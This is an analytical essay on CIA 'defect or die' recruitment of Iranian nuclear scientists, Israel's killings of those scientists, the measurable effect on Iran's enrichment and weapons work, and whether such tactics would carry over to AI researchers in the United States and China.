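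Because the scientists were hard to reach inside Iran, the CIA secretly paid for academic conferences in friendly or neutral countries, where its officers could meet them. Golden reports that each conference cost the agency between $500,000 and $2 million, and that the host institutions didn't know where the money came from. White House officials wanted to spread word of the offer widely among Iranians, but the CIA fought to keep the program small so that Iran's security services wouldn't notice it.

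### How much did it slow Iran?

By late 2007 fewer than six well-placed Iranians had defected. They came from the middle and upper ranks of the program, but American officials considered none of them essential, and none could give a comprehensive account of Iran's work. A former official who took part admitted that Iran had replacements, but insisted that "we did slow the program." Golden's source also said that the defections hindered Iran. Neither man estimated the delay in months.

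Even if both are right, the delay could be tiny. If five average specialists left a program of 500 and Iran replaced them within a year, the simple formula would give a delay of about two days. If each did ten times as much work as an average colleague and took two years to replace, the delay would be just over a month. Fear of further defections may have added to the delay, since Iran let scientists attend conferences only some of the time and sent guards with them when they went.

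The part of Iran's program that outsiders could observe kept growing. UN inspectors counted about 3,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant in November 2007 and more than 8,000 two years later. Iran might have installed the centrifuges sooner if nobody had defected, but there is no obvious sign in these counts of a shortage of experts.

American intelligence agencies also concluded in December 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. If they were right, the CIA began removing people two years after that work had stopped. The defections could then only have slowed enrichment or made it harder to resume work on a weapon.

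The CIA's two aims also conflicted, because scientists who leave can't report on what happens next, and those who stay as informants continue to work for the program. Former CIA officer Bruce Riedel told AFP that when somebody volunteers to defect, the agency typically asks them to stay and keep supplying information.

### What a former officer told the New Yorker

David Kirkpatrick's "He Helped Stop Iran from Getting the Bomb", published in the New Yorker in spring 2026, gives a much fuller account. Its main source is Kevin Chalker, whom the CIA assigned to work against Iran's nuclear weapons program right after his training, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 4/7/26* (2026).

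As Chalker understands it, the Pentagon had suggested sending commandos to kill important Iranian scientists, and the CIA proposed recruiting them instead. Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists* quotes his paraphrase of the agency's argument, which ended, "if they say no, then you can kill them." President George W. Bush then authorized secret operations to stop Iran from building a bomb. Chalker says he offered scientists and their families a comfortable life in the United States and told the scientists they would be assassinated if they refused.

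He has a personal interest in the story. SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran* says he wanted to repair his reputation after bad press and a lawsuit, and felt the CIA had not supported him. It also says Kirkpatrick corroborated the essentials and corrected some exaggerations. Some claims in the story are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Support beyond Chalker's own word |
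|---|---|
| The CIA proposed recruitment in place of killing | A more senior CIA official confirmed the broad outline |
| The CIA sometimes gave Israel information that helped it find and kill a scientist | Other former officials, unnamed, told Kirkpatrick this |
| Three-quarters of the scientists he approached agreed to cooperate | Other sources confirmed that he was effective, according to SpyTalk |
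| The scientists who refused were killed | None; he could not name any scientist killed by Americans, and Kirkpatrick found no evidence of such killings |
| Information from defectors served the Stuxnet cyberattack, the 2015 nuclear deal and the 2025 air strikes | Partial, and strongest for the deal |

The success rate may be consistent with the fewer than six defections by 2007, though six defections would mean only eight approaches if three-quarters of those approached had left Iran. Chalker may have recruited many of his scientists later, and agreeing to cooperate didn't always mean leaving. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, summarizing the article, describes a scientist with access to Natanz who had agreed to defect when CIA headquarters decided to send him back into Iran as a source.

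Kirkpatrick interviewed Gary Samore, who worked on the nuclear deal for the Obama administration. Samore said negotiators trusted the deal to cover all of Iran's enrichment because the CIA had such a thorough picture of the program, in places as detailed as blueprints, but he couldn't trace any piece of this intelligence to a particular defector. Hvylya reports, without naming a source, that the Pentagon used defectors' knowledge to build full-size underground copies of Iranian facilities, and that the Air Force based its plans for the 2025 strikes on these copies.

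The evidence linking Chalker's recruits to Stuxnet, which destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, comes mostly from Chalker himself. The CIA had other sources on Natanz. One, an Iranian engineer, told Reuters (Schectman and Sharafedin 2022) that he had given the agency a map of the site's electricity supply, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the map helped the sabotage. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had provided information and access. The attack might therefore have gone ahead without Chalker's recruits.

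If the claims are true, the defectors' information probably hurt Iran's program more than the loss of their work did, mainly through the air strikes. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet within months, but the 2025 strikes hit entire enrichment plants. The information delayed Iran only because the United States was willing to sabotage and bomb its facilities.

### Is "defect or die" an alternative to killing?

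A scientist whom somebody already plans to kill is better off with an offer of escape. One of Chalker's colleagues described it as "throwing them a lifeline." The recruiting state also gains more from a defection than from a killing, because both remove the scientist from the program but only a defector can answer questions.

The threat works only if scientists believe it, though, and they will believe it only if they think others have died. A former senior CIA official told Kirkpatrick that all that mattered was that scientists believed the threat, whether or not the United States ever acted on it. Israel's killings made it believable. The American offer therefore depended on the killings it was supposed to make unnecessary. If the CIA helped Israel find its targets, the offer and the killings were even more closely connected.

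It is unclear how often officers made the threat. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Golden mentions it. Most of the killings attributed to Israel took place from 2010 onwards, so a scientist approached in 2005 or 2006 would have had less reason to fear assassination. The threat may have been one officer's method or a later addition, or earlier sources may have preferred to leave it out.

Whether the offer saved lives depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose Chalker is right that everyone who refused died, and that a quarter of those he approached refused. The offer then saved lives only if more than a quarter of the people he approached would otherwise have been killed. That is plausible if Bush had been ready to approve the Pentagon's proposal, but much less so if the CIA drew Israel's attention to people whom nobody had planned to kill.

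Killing a civilian scientist would violate international law, as Kirkpatrick points out. A government that threatens to kill scientists unless they defect can't fairly call their defection voluntary. This "defect or die" policy is a form of targeted killing that spares those who comply. An offer that a scientist can safely refuse is a real alternative, but it would probably persuade fewer people.

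### Shahram Amiri's return

Defectors can also change their minds. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian specialist in measuring radioactive materials, disappeared in 2009 on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. A year later he appeared in contradictory videos filmed in the United States. In one he said that American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him, and in another that he wanted to earn a doctorate in America, according to AP's *Iran says it executed nuclear scientist in US spy mystery* (2016). In July 2010 he went to the Iranian interests section in Washington and demanded to go home.

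American officials insisted that he had come willingly. They said in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2010) that he had been a CIA informant inside Iran for several years and a source for the 2007 intelligence estimate. The CIA had promised him a new identity and benefits worth about $5 million. The money came from a secret program to induce Iranians with nuclear knowledge to defect, according to a Washington Post report cited in AP's *CIA paid Iranian scientist $5 million*. He couldn't take the money back to Iran because American sanctions prohibited the transfer.

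Internal emails fit the American version better than Amiri's. Nine days before Amiri reached Tehran, a former State Department envoy wrote that "our friend has to be given a way out", apparently about him, which suggests officials were looking for a way to let him leave. The emails don't show how he came to the United States. His wife and son had stayed in Iran, and American officials thought pressure on his family might have brought him back, according to Reuters' *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S* (2016). Amiri denied it.

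Iran welcomed him as a hero, then arrested him. It executed him on August 3, 2016, according to Iran Human Rights' *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist (UPDATE)* (2016). His mother said he had not had a fair trial.

The CIA lost an informant when it brought Amiri out of Iran, and his departure may have done little to delay Iran's program, since he is not believed to have been central to weapons design. American officials admitted at the time that his return to Iran might deter future defectors, and his execution can only have increased that risk.

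### What happened to other CIA sources

Iran began searching aggressively for informants in 2009. Schectman and Sharafedin interviewed six Iranians who had served between five and ten years in prison for spying. The engineer who supplied the Natanz map said he never heard from the CIA again, even after his release in 2019.

He had used a flawed messaging system that made him easy for Iranian investigators to identify. Two independent analysts concluded that the system might have exposed at least 20 other Iranian informants. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* links a network of 885 websites to the system with high confidence. The CIA kept better tools for its most valued sources, so the nuclear scientists it valued most may have been safer. Even so, the agency reportedly warned in internal cables in 2021 that it had lost most of its spies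 in Iran.

Similar losses in China matter more for AI. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) reports that former officials did not think one alleged traitor could explain all the damage there in 2011 and 2012, and suspected that China had broken into the CIA's communications. A Chinese AI researcher considering dealing with the CIA has good reason to doubt its promises of protection.

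### Paying weapons scientists to stay home

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists suddenly earned very little, and Western governments worried that Iran, Iraq or North Korea might hire them. Congress set aside 750 visas for former Soviet scientists in 1992, but the larger effort was to keep them where they were. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began to fund projects in 1994. A sister center opened in Kyiv, and both paid weapons scientists to do civilian research at home.

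The best evidence of the effect of Western grants comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received grants were significantly less likely to say so. The grants may not explain the whole difference, since the scientists who won them probably had better prospects at home anyway. Many of those who would consider moving might also never do so.

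Grants from the investor George Soros provide a cleaner test, although they went to scientists in general, not specifically to weapons experts. In the early 1990s his foundation gave $500 each to more than 28,000 former Soviet scientists whose publication records met a cut-off. The economist Ina Ganguli compared scientists just above and below the cut-off and found that the grants more than doubled publications and made recipients more likely to stay in research. The grants totaled about $14 million, less than the CIA would have spent on three defectors at Amiri's price.

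Some of the money meant for weapons scientists went to other people. In 2007, American auditors reviewed projects in a related US Department of Energy program and found that more than half of the 6,450 scientists involved claimed no weapons experience. Some knowledge also leaked despite the grants. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2011 that a foreign expert with a background in his own country's nuclear weapons program had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

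The centers were meant to stop know-how from spreading to other countries, and they did nothing to slow Russia's own weapons program. Some grants may have helped it by keeping weapons institutes open. But scientists could take the money openly, without abandoning their families or risking execution. The arrangement needed Russia's consent, though, and it weakened once Russia no longer wanted it. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the Moscow center later moved to Kazakhstan.

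A government that wants to slow a rival's AI program would find this model hard to copy, because the rival would have to agree and well-paid AI researchers don't need a $500 grant. The model would be more useful if a large AI company or state program collapsed and left experienced people looking for work, possibly in countries that nobody had worried about before.

### What would differ for AI researchers?

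Most AI researchers who want to leave don't need an intelligence service's help. Iranian nuclear scientists had no realistic way to apply to foreign weapons laboratories, but a Chinese AI researcher who is free to travel can take a job at an American company and keep their name, career and contact with relatives. Government help matters mainly for people whom exit controls hold back. As Beijing requires more researchers to get approval before travelling, moves that used to be ordinary job changes may become defections.

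Money would also be less persuasive. Amiri's $5 million is small next to what Meta reportedly offered some of its recruits. A government could leave the pay to a company, but a defector who needs a new identity can't publish or lead a well-known team. The centrifuge engineer Golden describes cared enough about his career that he would leave only if he could do a doctorate, and an ambitious AI researcher might be just as unwilling to disappear from the field. The employer would also have to trust that the defector wasn't still working for the other side.

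Much of what AI defectors know would go out of date quickly. Nuclear information can stay useful for longer. Iran's basic centrifuge came from a European design of the 1970s, and the layout of an underground enrichment hall is fixed, so information from the 2000s could still help to plan an air strike in 2025. But if rivals can reproduce a new AI training method in six months, and a defector needs three months to get out and three more to pass security checks, the method gives the new employer no advantage by the time the defector starts work. Good judgment about which experiments to run lasts longer, but the employer can also get that from an ordinary recruit.

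A defector's knowledge of a program's current state could be much more valuable. A single employee may know how capable the unreleased models are, how much compute the next training run will use, or whether a secret military project exists. Iran's early defectors couldn't describe their whole program, but many people at an AI company may use its newest models long before the public does. If a government wrongly fears that a rival is about to pull ahead, one well-placed defector could persuade it to drop plans for sabotage.

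Iraq's defectors show both the benefit and the danger of inducing defections. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in 1995, Iraq handed over documents about nuclear and biological work it had been hiding. He returned the following year and was killed within days. Another defector, code-named Curveball, invented mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to justify the 2003 invasion. A defecting AI researcher would have similar reasons to exaggerate, and a rival could send a fake defector, as CIA officials feared Iran would.

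At present, China would learn more from an American defector than the United States would from a Chinese one, because the leading American companies publish less about their models than DeepSeek does. Americans can also leave their country freely, so Beijing could simply offer them jobs. Chinese defectors would become more valuable to Washington if China's draft export controls kept more of its models and training methods secret.

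## What did killing nuclear scientists do to Iran's program?

The killings that made the CIA's threats believable were also meant to slow Iran's program directly. Yet Iran enriched more uranium after the killings of 2010 to 2012, and it expanded enrichment further after its best-known nuclear scientist was killed in 2020. Israel's much larger campaign of killings, begun in June 2025, probably did set back Iran's ability to build a weapon. But Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from the deaths.

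### Who died

To build a uranium bomb, a country has to enrich uranium in centrifuges, to about 90% for a typical weapon. It also needs specialists to design, test and build the device that makes the uranium explode, which analysts call weaponization. Most of the scientists killed had worked on weaponization, while UN inspectors mainly measure enrichment.

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed a physics professor, a nuclear engineer, an electrical engineer and an official at the Natanz enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security identifies the professor and the nuclear engineer as leaders of the Amad Plan, Iran's organized weapons program, which ended in 2003. Another Amad leader, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, survived an attack in November 2010 and became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization the following year.

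In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had run the Amad Plan and later founded SPND, a defense ministry research organization that took in many of the plan's scientists.

Counts for these years vary because analysts disagree about which deaths to include. Tobey's count starts with a physicist who died of gas poisoning in 2007, possibly in an industrial accident. The Institute counts six killings before June 2025, most of them in 2010–2012 and 2020. Jordan and Whitlark count ten from 2007 onwards.

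In June 2025 Israel killed far more people and, for the first time, openly took responsibility. *Killing the 'brain trust'*, a Washington Post investigation by Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues (2026), reports that Israeli analysts listed the 100 most important nuclear scientists in Iran, then cut the list to about a dozen. Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025) gives the Israeli military's early death toll and a higher one from Israel's ambassador to France. Airwars cites a count by the Council on Foreign Relations.

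| Deaths in June 2025 | Who counted | Whom the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Israeli military | Scientists killed in the opening wave |
| At least 10 | Council on Foreign Relations | Scientists killed up to the day before the war ended |
| 11 | Israeli military, later list | Senior scientists killed during the whole war |
| At least 14 | Israel's ambassador to France | Physicists and nuclear engineers |
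| 19 | Institute for Science and International Security | The 11 on the Israeli list and 8 others named in Iranian media |

The highest count of those killed is the least reliable measure of how much weapons expertise Iran lost. The Institute found no public evidence that any of the eight people it adds had worked for SPND or the Amad Plan. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list, and another was an AI researcher who may have died only because a building across from his home exploded.

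The 11 scientists on the Israeli list are a better guide. All had worked for SPND or been affiliated with it, six of them as senior managers. At least nine had belonged to the Amad Plan. Six were experts in explosives, and others specialized in computer simulation, test measurements or the component that starts the chain reaction. Their average age was 60.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. The first wave of strikes killed SPND's chairman, and its head of research died about a month later, according to Salem and Shalev's CNN report, *US and Israel are determined to wipe out Iran's nuclear expertise*. There is no reliable total of scientists killed in 2026. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced several deaths in March, but DefenseMirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) includes a man who had died the previous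 June in its list of the recent dead, so anyone adding up the reports could count some people twice.

### What happened to enrichment

Reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) make it possible to compare Iran's enrichment before and after each round of killings, at least until June 2025.

| Killings | Enrichment before | Enrichment after | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
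| 2010–2012 | Below 5%, with about 3,800 centrifuges running | Up to 20%, with more than 9,000 running by late 2012 | Stuxnet and heavier sanctions |
| November 2020 | Up to 4.5% | 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April | Collapse of the 2015 nuclear deal, and sabotage at Natanz |
| June 2025 | Up to 60%, with about 18,000 centrifuges running | None that inspectors can confirm | Bombing of the main nuclear sites |
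| 2026 | None that inspectors can confirm | None that inspectors can confirm | More bombing, and the death of the supreme leader |

The growth after 2010 doesn't prove that the killings had no effect, since the program might have grown faster without them. Only one of the four victims is known to have worked at an enrichment plant, so there was little reason to expect a shortage of centrifuge experts. In January 2012, the month that man was killed, Iran announced that it had begun enriching to 20% at its underground Fordow plant, as The Diplomat's *Are Iran Assassinations Working?* noted.

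Enrichment also depends on political decisions. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20% and limits on inspections. Members had drafted it before he died, mainly in response to American sanctions, so his death probably sped up the vote but wasn't the main reason for it. In April 2021, two days after an explosion at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%. Yet it had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal, although none of its scientists had been assassinated in the previous three years.

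By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The IAEA's director general says this could be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* estimates that Iran also had nearly 4,000 idle centrifuges, which may have survived the bombing more easily than spinning ones.

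Since then, inspectors have been unable to check the stockpile. In November 2026 the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Satellite images are a partial substitute for inspections. Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) found no large-scale rebuilding at the three main bombed sites by March 2026. However, Iran had fortified and expanded a deep underground site near Natanz that inspectors have never visited.

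### What happened to the weapons work

Most evidence on weaponization comes from intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear archive that Israel stole in 2018. The killings of 2010–2012 came years after Iran ended the Amad Plan, its organized nuclear weapons program, so they could only have disrupted scattered research and the effort to preserve skills for later.

Fakhrizadeh's death didn't end the research at SPND. From 2023 the CIA collected intelligence that SPND scientists were looking for faster ways to build a bomb, in case Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei lifted his religious ban on nuclear weapons. Mekhennet and colleagues report that the agency thought Iran could make a crude device in about six months, though not one a missile could carry. Neither the CIA nor Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, believed that Iran had begun building one.

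This is fairly strong evidence that SPND could work without its founder. His death may still have set the program back, because the research might have started earlier or gone further under him. Iran may have turned to a cruder design because it had lost the people who could make a better one, but a crude design would also have made sense if the government wanted a bomb quickly.

### The case that Iran lost people it can't easily replace

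The Institute for Science and International Security argues that the June 2025 killings differed in more than scale from the earlier ones, which it considers disruptive in the short term but manageable. It reasons that Iran's weapons research was so secret that probably only a few people knew the latest work and how the parts were supposed to fit together. Within days, Israel killed many of the people most likely to have this knowledge, so they had no chance to teach their successors.

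Israel also destroyed things that could have helped those successors. According to the Institute, Israel hit a copy of the nuclear archive, laboratories and test sites. Besides threatening other scientists, it offered rewards to informants, so a young physicist who joins a secret project now has to consider that a colleague may be reporting on it.

Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that Iran moved the surviving scientists and their families to guarded villas and replaced those who taught at universities. Even scientists willing to continue will probably get less done in hiding, away from their students and laboratories.

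A well-known theory supports the Institute's argument. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design relies so heavily on tacit knowledge that a long enough break could "uninvent" the bomb. Later designers would have to rediscover much of what their predecessors knew. Al Majalla points out that the break would have to last a whole generation, with no experienced people left to teach the next one, and that Israel hasn't achieved this.

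Some of the Institute's own evidence suggests that Iran had prepared for such losses. Ten of the 11 senior scientists held university posts, which the Institute says they used to train people whom the secret program could later recruit. In meetings in 2003, two Amad leaders also urged colleagues to document everything they had done so far, though notes can't replace experience, and Israel may have destroyed many of them.

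Iran's experts had tested and simulated bomb components, but as far as anyone knows they had never assembled a working bomb. Their successors would have had to learn many of the remaining steps even if the older scientists had been alive to advise them.

### The case that Iran can recover and may want a bomb more

Jordan and Whitlark doubt that killing scientists can do more than delay a country's nuclear program, and they warn that it can harden the country's resolve. They point out that thousands of other scientists may be working in Iran. The nuclear complex at Isfahan alone employs thousands, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Most of them presumably know nothing about bomb design, but they give Iran a large pool to recruit from.

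Tobey expected the killings to do no more than delay Iran's program, because nuclear programs involve hundreds of important people and a country able to support such a program can usually survive losing several of them. He also thought an attacker would struggle to choose the right targets. Past achievements don't show whose skills the program will need next, and as a program moves from research to production, engineers and technicians can become more valuable than famous physicists.

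That warning applies to June 2025, when Israel mostly killed men who had made their names in a program that ended two decades earlier. Israel seems to have reached the same conclusion. In 2026, an Israeli security source told CNN that the targets now included people who could replace the dead. One victim that year was a nuclear scientist who had begun his doctorate around 2010, when the killings were already in the news, so they didn't deter at least one student from entering the field.

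Several analysts think the lost expertise matters less than the uranium. Pavel Podvig, an expert on nuclear arsenals, told the Associated Press that once a country has the material, "the rest is reasonably well-known." Former American diplomat Mark Fitzpatrick expects the next generation of doctoral students to work out the remaining steps from surviving blueprints. Both may be right about a crude bomb but underestimate how long Iran would need to build a warhead compact enough for a missile.

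The evidence that killings strengthen the wish for a bomb is weaker. Thousands attended the funerals in 2025, and Iran put up posters honoring the dead scientists as martyrs. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian deaths in five of the attacks on scientists, including a two-month-old baby, which must have added to the anger.

Killing scientists evidently didn't make Iran's leaders rush to build a bomb. Khamenei kept his ban on nuclear weapons through the killings of 2010–2012 and 2020. Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in 2015, three years after the 2010–2012 killings, and offered to dilute its stockpile shortly before the 2026 war. The strikes that killed Khamenei may have changed Iran's position on building a bomb, but the cause would then be the attack on the whole government rather than the loss of scientists.

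Jordan and Whitlark's dataset can't settle the question either. Its nearly 100 instances come from only nine national programs, so they are far from 100 independent tests. Whitlark had earlier described 48 cases in a talk at NDISC, a security studies center at the University of Notre Dame, which suggests that the total depends a good deal on what researchers find and decide to include. States also attack the programs they fear most, so if those programs keep advancing, it may be because they were unusually strong to begin with rather than because the attacks failed.

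Killings can also make the program harder to observe, so an attacker can delay it but become less certain of how far away the bomb is. Tobey predicted that Iran could use them as a reason to withhold scientists' names from inspectors or to stop cooperating. The law Iran passed after Fakhrizadeh's death led to cuts in inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021. Nobody outside Iran now knows how many machines it may have stored elsewhere.

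### How long was the delay?

Most public estimates come from people with a reason to exaggerate or deny the damage. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said the deaths had set the program back by "quite a number of years." An Israeli commander who helped plan the attacks called them a major setback for the program. Both were defending their own government's operation, and that government also hoped the attacks would frighten other scientists.

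Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, told Frontline that the killings had had "zero impact" because the victims were university lecturers who didn't work for his organization. But the weapons specialists worked for SPND, which belongs to the defense ministry, so their deaths could have hurt the weapons program without affecting his organization. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, admitted that their deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill. His statement is more believable because Iranian officials have reason to play down the damage, but he was speaking about a university and didn't estimate how long filling the gap would take.

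The simple formula for delay shows what would have to be true for the ambassador's claim to hold. These estimates assume that the 100 scientists on Israel's initial list made up the whole weapons effort and that 11 of them died. If the 11 were average and Iran replaced them in two years, the delay would be a little over a month. If each did ten times as much work as each of the others and took three years to replace, the delay would be about ten months. For a delay of two years, Iran would have to have lost all of its effective work on weapons and needed four years to rebuild it.

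Even a delay of ten months in weaponization might not postpone the bomb at all. Suppose that Iran works on the device while it produces the uranium, and that it needs *W* months for the device and *M* months for the uranium. The bomb then takes as long as the slower of the two:

time to a bomb = max(*W*, *M*)

Killing weapons scientists lengthens the time Iran needs to design and build the weapon itself, and bombing enrichment plants lengthens the time it needs to produce weapons-grade uranium. Iran can do both at once, so the slower task determines when it has a bomb. Suppose the killings extend the weapon work from 12 months to 22. If the bombing means the uranium will take 24 months, the killings add no delay. If Iran can recover its 60% uranium and finish enriching it in three months, they delay the bomb by 10 months. The killings therefore matter most if the bombing failed to keep the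 uranium out of Iran's hands.

It is unclear which of these situations Iran is in. In March 2026 the IAEA believed that a little over 200 kilograms of the 60% uranium lay underground at Isfahan. According to the Arms Control Association, American intelligence thought Iran could reach it through a small opening but was confident it would detect any attempt. The location of the rest is uncertain. Iran would also have to turn the uranium into metal, and the bombing destroyed its main plant for this.

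Officials from Israel, the United States and the IAEA told the Washington Post that Iran's nuclear program had probably been set back by years, but they were describing the program as a whole, not the effect of the killings alone. The IAEA has less reason to exaggerate than the two governments, though its inspectors haven't seen the damaged sites.

Forecasts of how soon Iran could build a bomb imply a shorter combined delay from the killings and the bombing. Before the June 2025 war, the CIA estimated that Iran could build a crude device in about six months. In April 2026 Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, told CNN that a rapid effort could produce a weapon in one to two years. By August, experts quoted by the Hebrew edition of Ynet thought it could take less than a year. Taken at face value, these figures imply a delay of between a few months and a year and a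 half. However, the forecasters made different assumptions, and some may have had different kinds of bomb in mind.

The effect of the 2026 war is also disputed. The Institute counts between four and seven weaponization sites hit in that war, on top of five in June 2025, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. American intelligence agencies still judged that the time Iran would need for a bomb had barely changed. The Institute's president, David Albright, thinks the visible damage makes this hard to accept without more explanation. But if Iran's timeline depends on getting the uranium, losing more weapons specialists would not change how long it needs for a bomb.

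### Egypt and Iraq depended on foreigners

Egypt's rocket program shows how intimidation can work on experts who have somewhere else to go. In the early 1960s Egypt relied on German specialists, some of whom had worked on wartime rockets. Tobey recounts that in 1962 Mossad killed the head of a German company that bought parts for the program, and that it also tried to kill an electronics expert. Other Germans received threats. West Germany, embarrassed by the affair, encouraged its citizens to come home and helped some find jobs.

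Most of the specialists had left by the mid-1960s. Egypt never developed a reliable guidance system, and its program faded. The threats probably contributed, but so did the jobs in Germany and the cost of Egypt's war in Yemen. German engineers could return to normal lives at home, and Egypt had few people who could replace them. Egypt still obtained Scud missiles from the Soviet Union in the early 1970s.

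Iraq also bought much of its nuclear technology abroad, including a reactor from France and laboratories from Italy. In June 1980 an unidentified attacker killed the Egyptian scientist who, according to Tobey, led Iraq's nuclear program. Jordan and Whitlark add that Mossad allegedly bombed an Italian engineer's home and his company that year to warn off Europeans. Unlike the Germans in Egypt, the French and Italian companies mostly carried on, probably because their governments backed the contracts. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, which suggests it didn't think intimidation had done enough.

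After the bombing, Saddam Hussein released a leading Iraqi physicist from detention and put him in charge of a secret weapons program. By Iraqi accounts, its staff grew from several hundred to about 7,000 by the end of the decade. The bombing did more than the killing in Paris to provoke this expansion. The new program was harder to disrupt by frightening foreigners, because Iraqis did most of the work. It ended only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered it and destroyed its equipment.

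## Does the Iranian precedent carry over to AI researchers?

Few Iranians knew how to design a bomb, so Israel could hope to set back Iran's weapons work by killing 11 senior scientists. It could also claim responsibility, because Iran was in a poor position to retaliate. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI laboratories, each have many people with the relevant expertise and are well placed to retaliate. Killing researchers there would probably slow the work less and be far riskier.

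### How the two cases differ

| Iran's weapons scientists | AI researchers in the United States and China | Effect on killing as a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for the state on a secret weapons program | Mostly work for private companies on civilian and military products | More dangerous |
| Belonged to a small, closed group | Work in large teams at several laboratories that hire internationally | Less effective |
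| Had not yet built a weapon | Have already built models that work without them | Less effective |
| Lived in a country that Israel had already weakened | Live in nuclear powers that can answer in kind | More dangerous |

Frazier, who compares AI experts with nuclear scientists, concedes that most AI experts work for private companies and divide their time between commercial and defense products. An attacker who targeted the researchers behind a rival's military AI would therefore kill people who also build coding tools and shopping assistants, which would make the attack harder to defend in public. American laboratories also employ people from many countries, so the dead might include citizens of the attacker's allies.

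The size of the labor market matters more for the delay. If a laboratory of 300 lost 11 average researchers and replaced them in six months, the simple formula gives a delay of about three days. If each of the 11 did ten times as much work as a colleague and took a year to replace, the delay would be about seven weeks. Under the same assumption about output, the delay from losing the 11 Iranians was ten months, because they made up a larger share of a smaller group and would take three years to replace. A country with a second strong laboratory close behind the first would lose less than seven weeks.

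Fear could work better on AI researchers than on Iranian scientists, though. An engineer in California can resign and find other well-paid work, and foreign staff can go home, as the German specialists in Egypt did. China's exit controls would make it harder for its researchers to leave the country. An intimidation campaign might therefore hurt the United States more than China, which is a reason for Washington not to start one.

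Iran was also unusually weak relative to Israel in June 2025. Jordan and Whitlark's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* describes how Israel had already damaged Iran's allies Hamas and Hezbollah and destroyed air defenses around Tehran and near important nuclear sites. The Assad government in Syria, another ally, had fallen. No state could weaken China or the United States in this way before attacking their researchers.

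### Retaliation against scientists

Even a weakened Iran appears to have retaliated. In February 2012, a month after attackers killed the Natanz official in Tehran, a similar bomb wounded an Israeli diplomat's wife in New Delhi. Police found another bomb on an embassy employee's car in Georgia, and explosives went off in a house that Iranians had rented in Bangkok. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement. The targets were diplomats, but the timing and method suggested revenge for the scientists' deaths.

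Later plots targeted scientists themselves. In October 2024 Israeli authorities announced the arrest of seven East Jerusalem residents who, they said, had planned to kill an Israeli nuclear scientist for Iran. That month they also accused another man of agreeing to kill a scientist for $100,000. Both accounts come from Israeli security services, and by then Iran had other reasons for revenge, including Israeli strikes on its allies.

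On June 15, 2025, two days after Israel began its mass killing of scientists, Iranian missiles hit the Weizmann Institute of Science near Tel Aviv. They wrecked dozens of laboratories, many of them for biology and chemistry, but killed nobody there. Many Israelis saw the strike as retaliation for the killings, although the institute also has links to the defense industry.

Revenge can take years and reach the United States. In August 2022 the Justice Department charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards with plotting to murder former national security adviser John Bolton. The department said the likely motive was the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020.

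None of these attempts killed a scientist, but the state that made them had few options. China and the United States have many more, so their attempts could do more harm. Once either had killed the other's researchers, both governments might also suspect that a foreign state was behind any unexplained death. The man who threw a firebomb at an AI chief executive's home in April 2026 had no known link to a foreign state, but during a campaign of killings officials might have acted before establishing that.

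### Who is a lawful target in war?

The law of armed conflict would not cover an attack on an AI researcher today, because the United States and China are not at war. It would apply if they went to war, including to an attack that started the war. The Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* explains that lawyers disagree about whether Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict before June 13, 2025. Either way, the rules on whom a state may attack apply from the first attack.

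The basic rule, called distinction, requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a "direct part in hostilities." Neither Israel nor Iran has joined the 1977 treaty that contains these rules, but lawyers widely agree that the principles bind all states as customary law.

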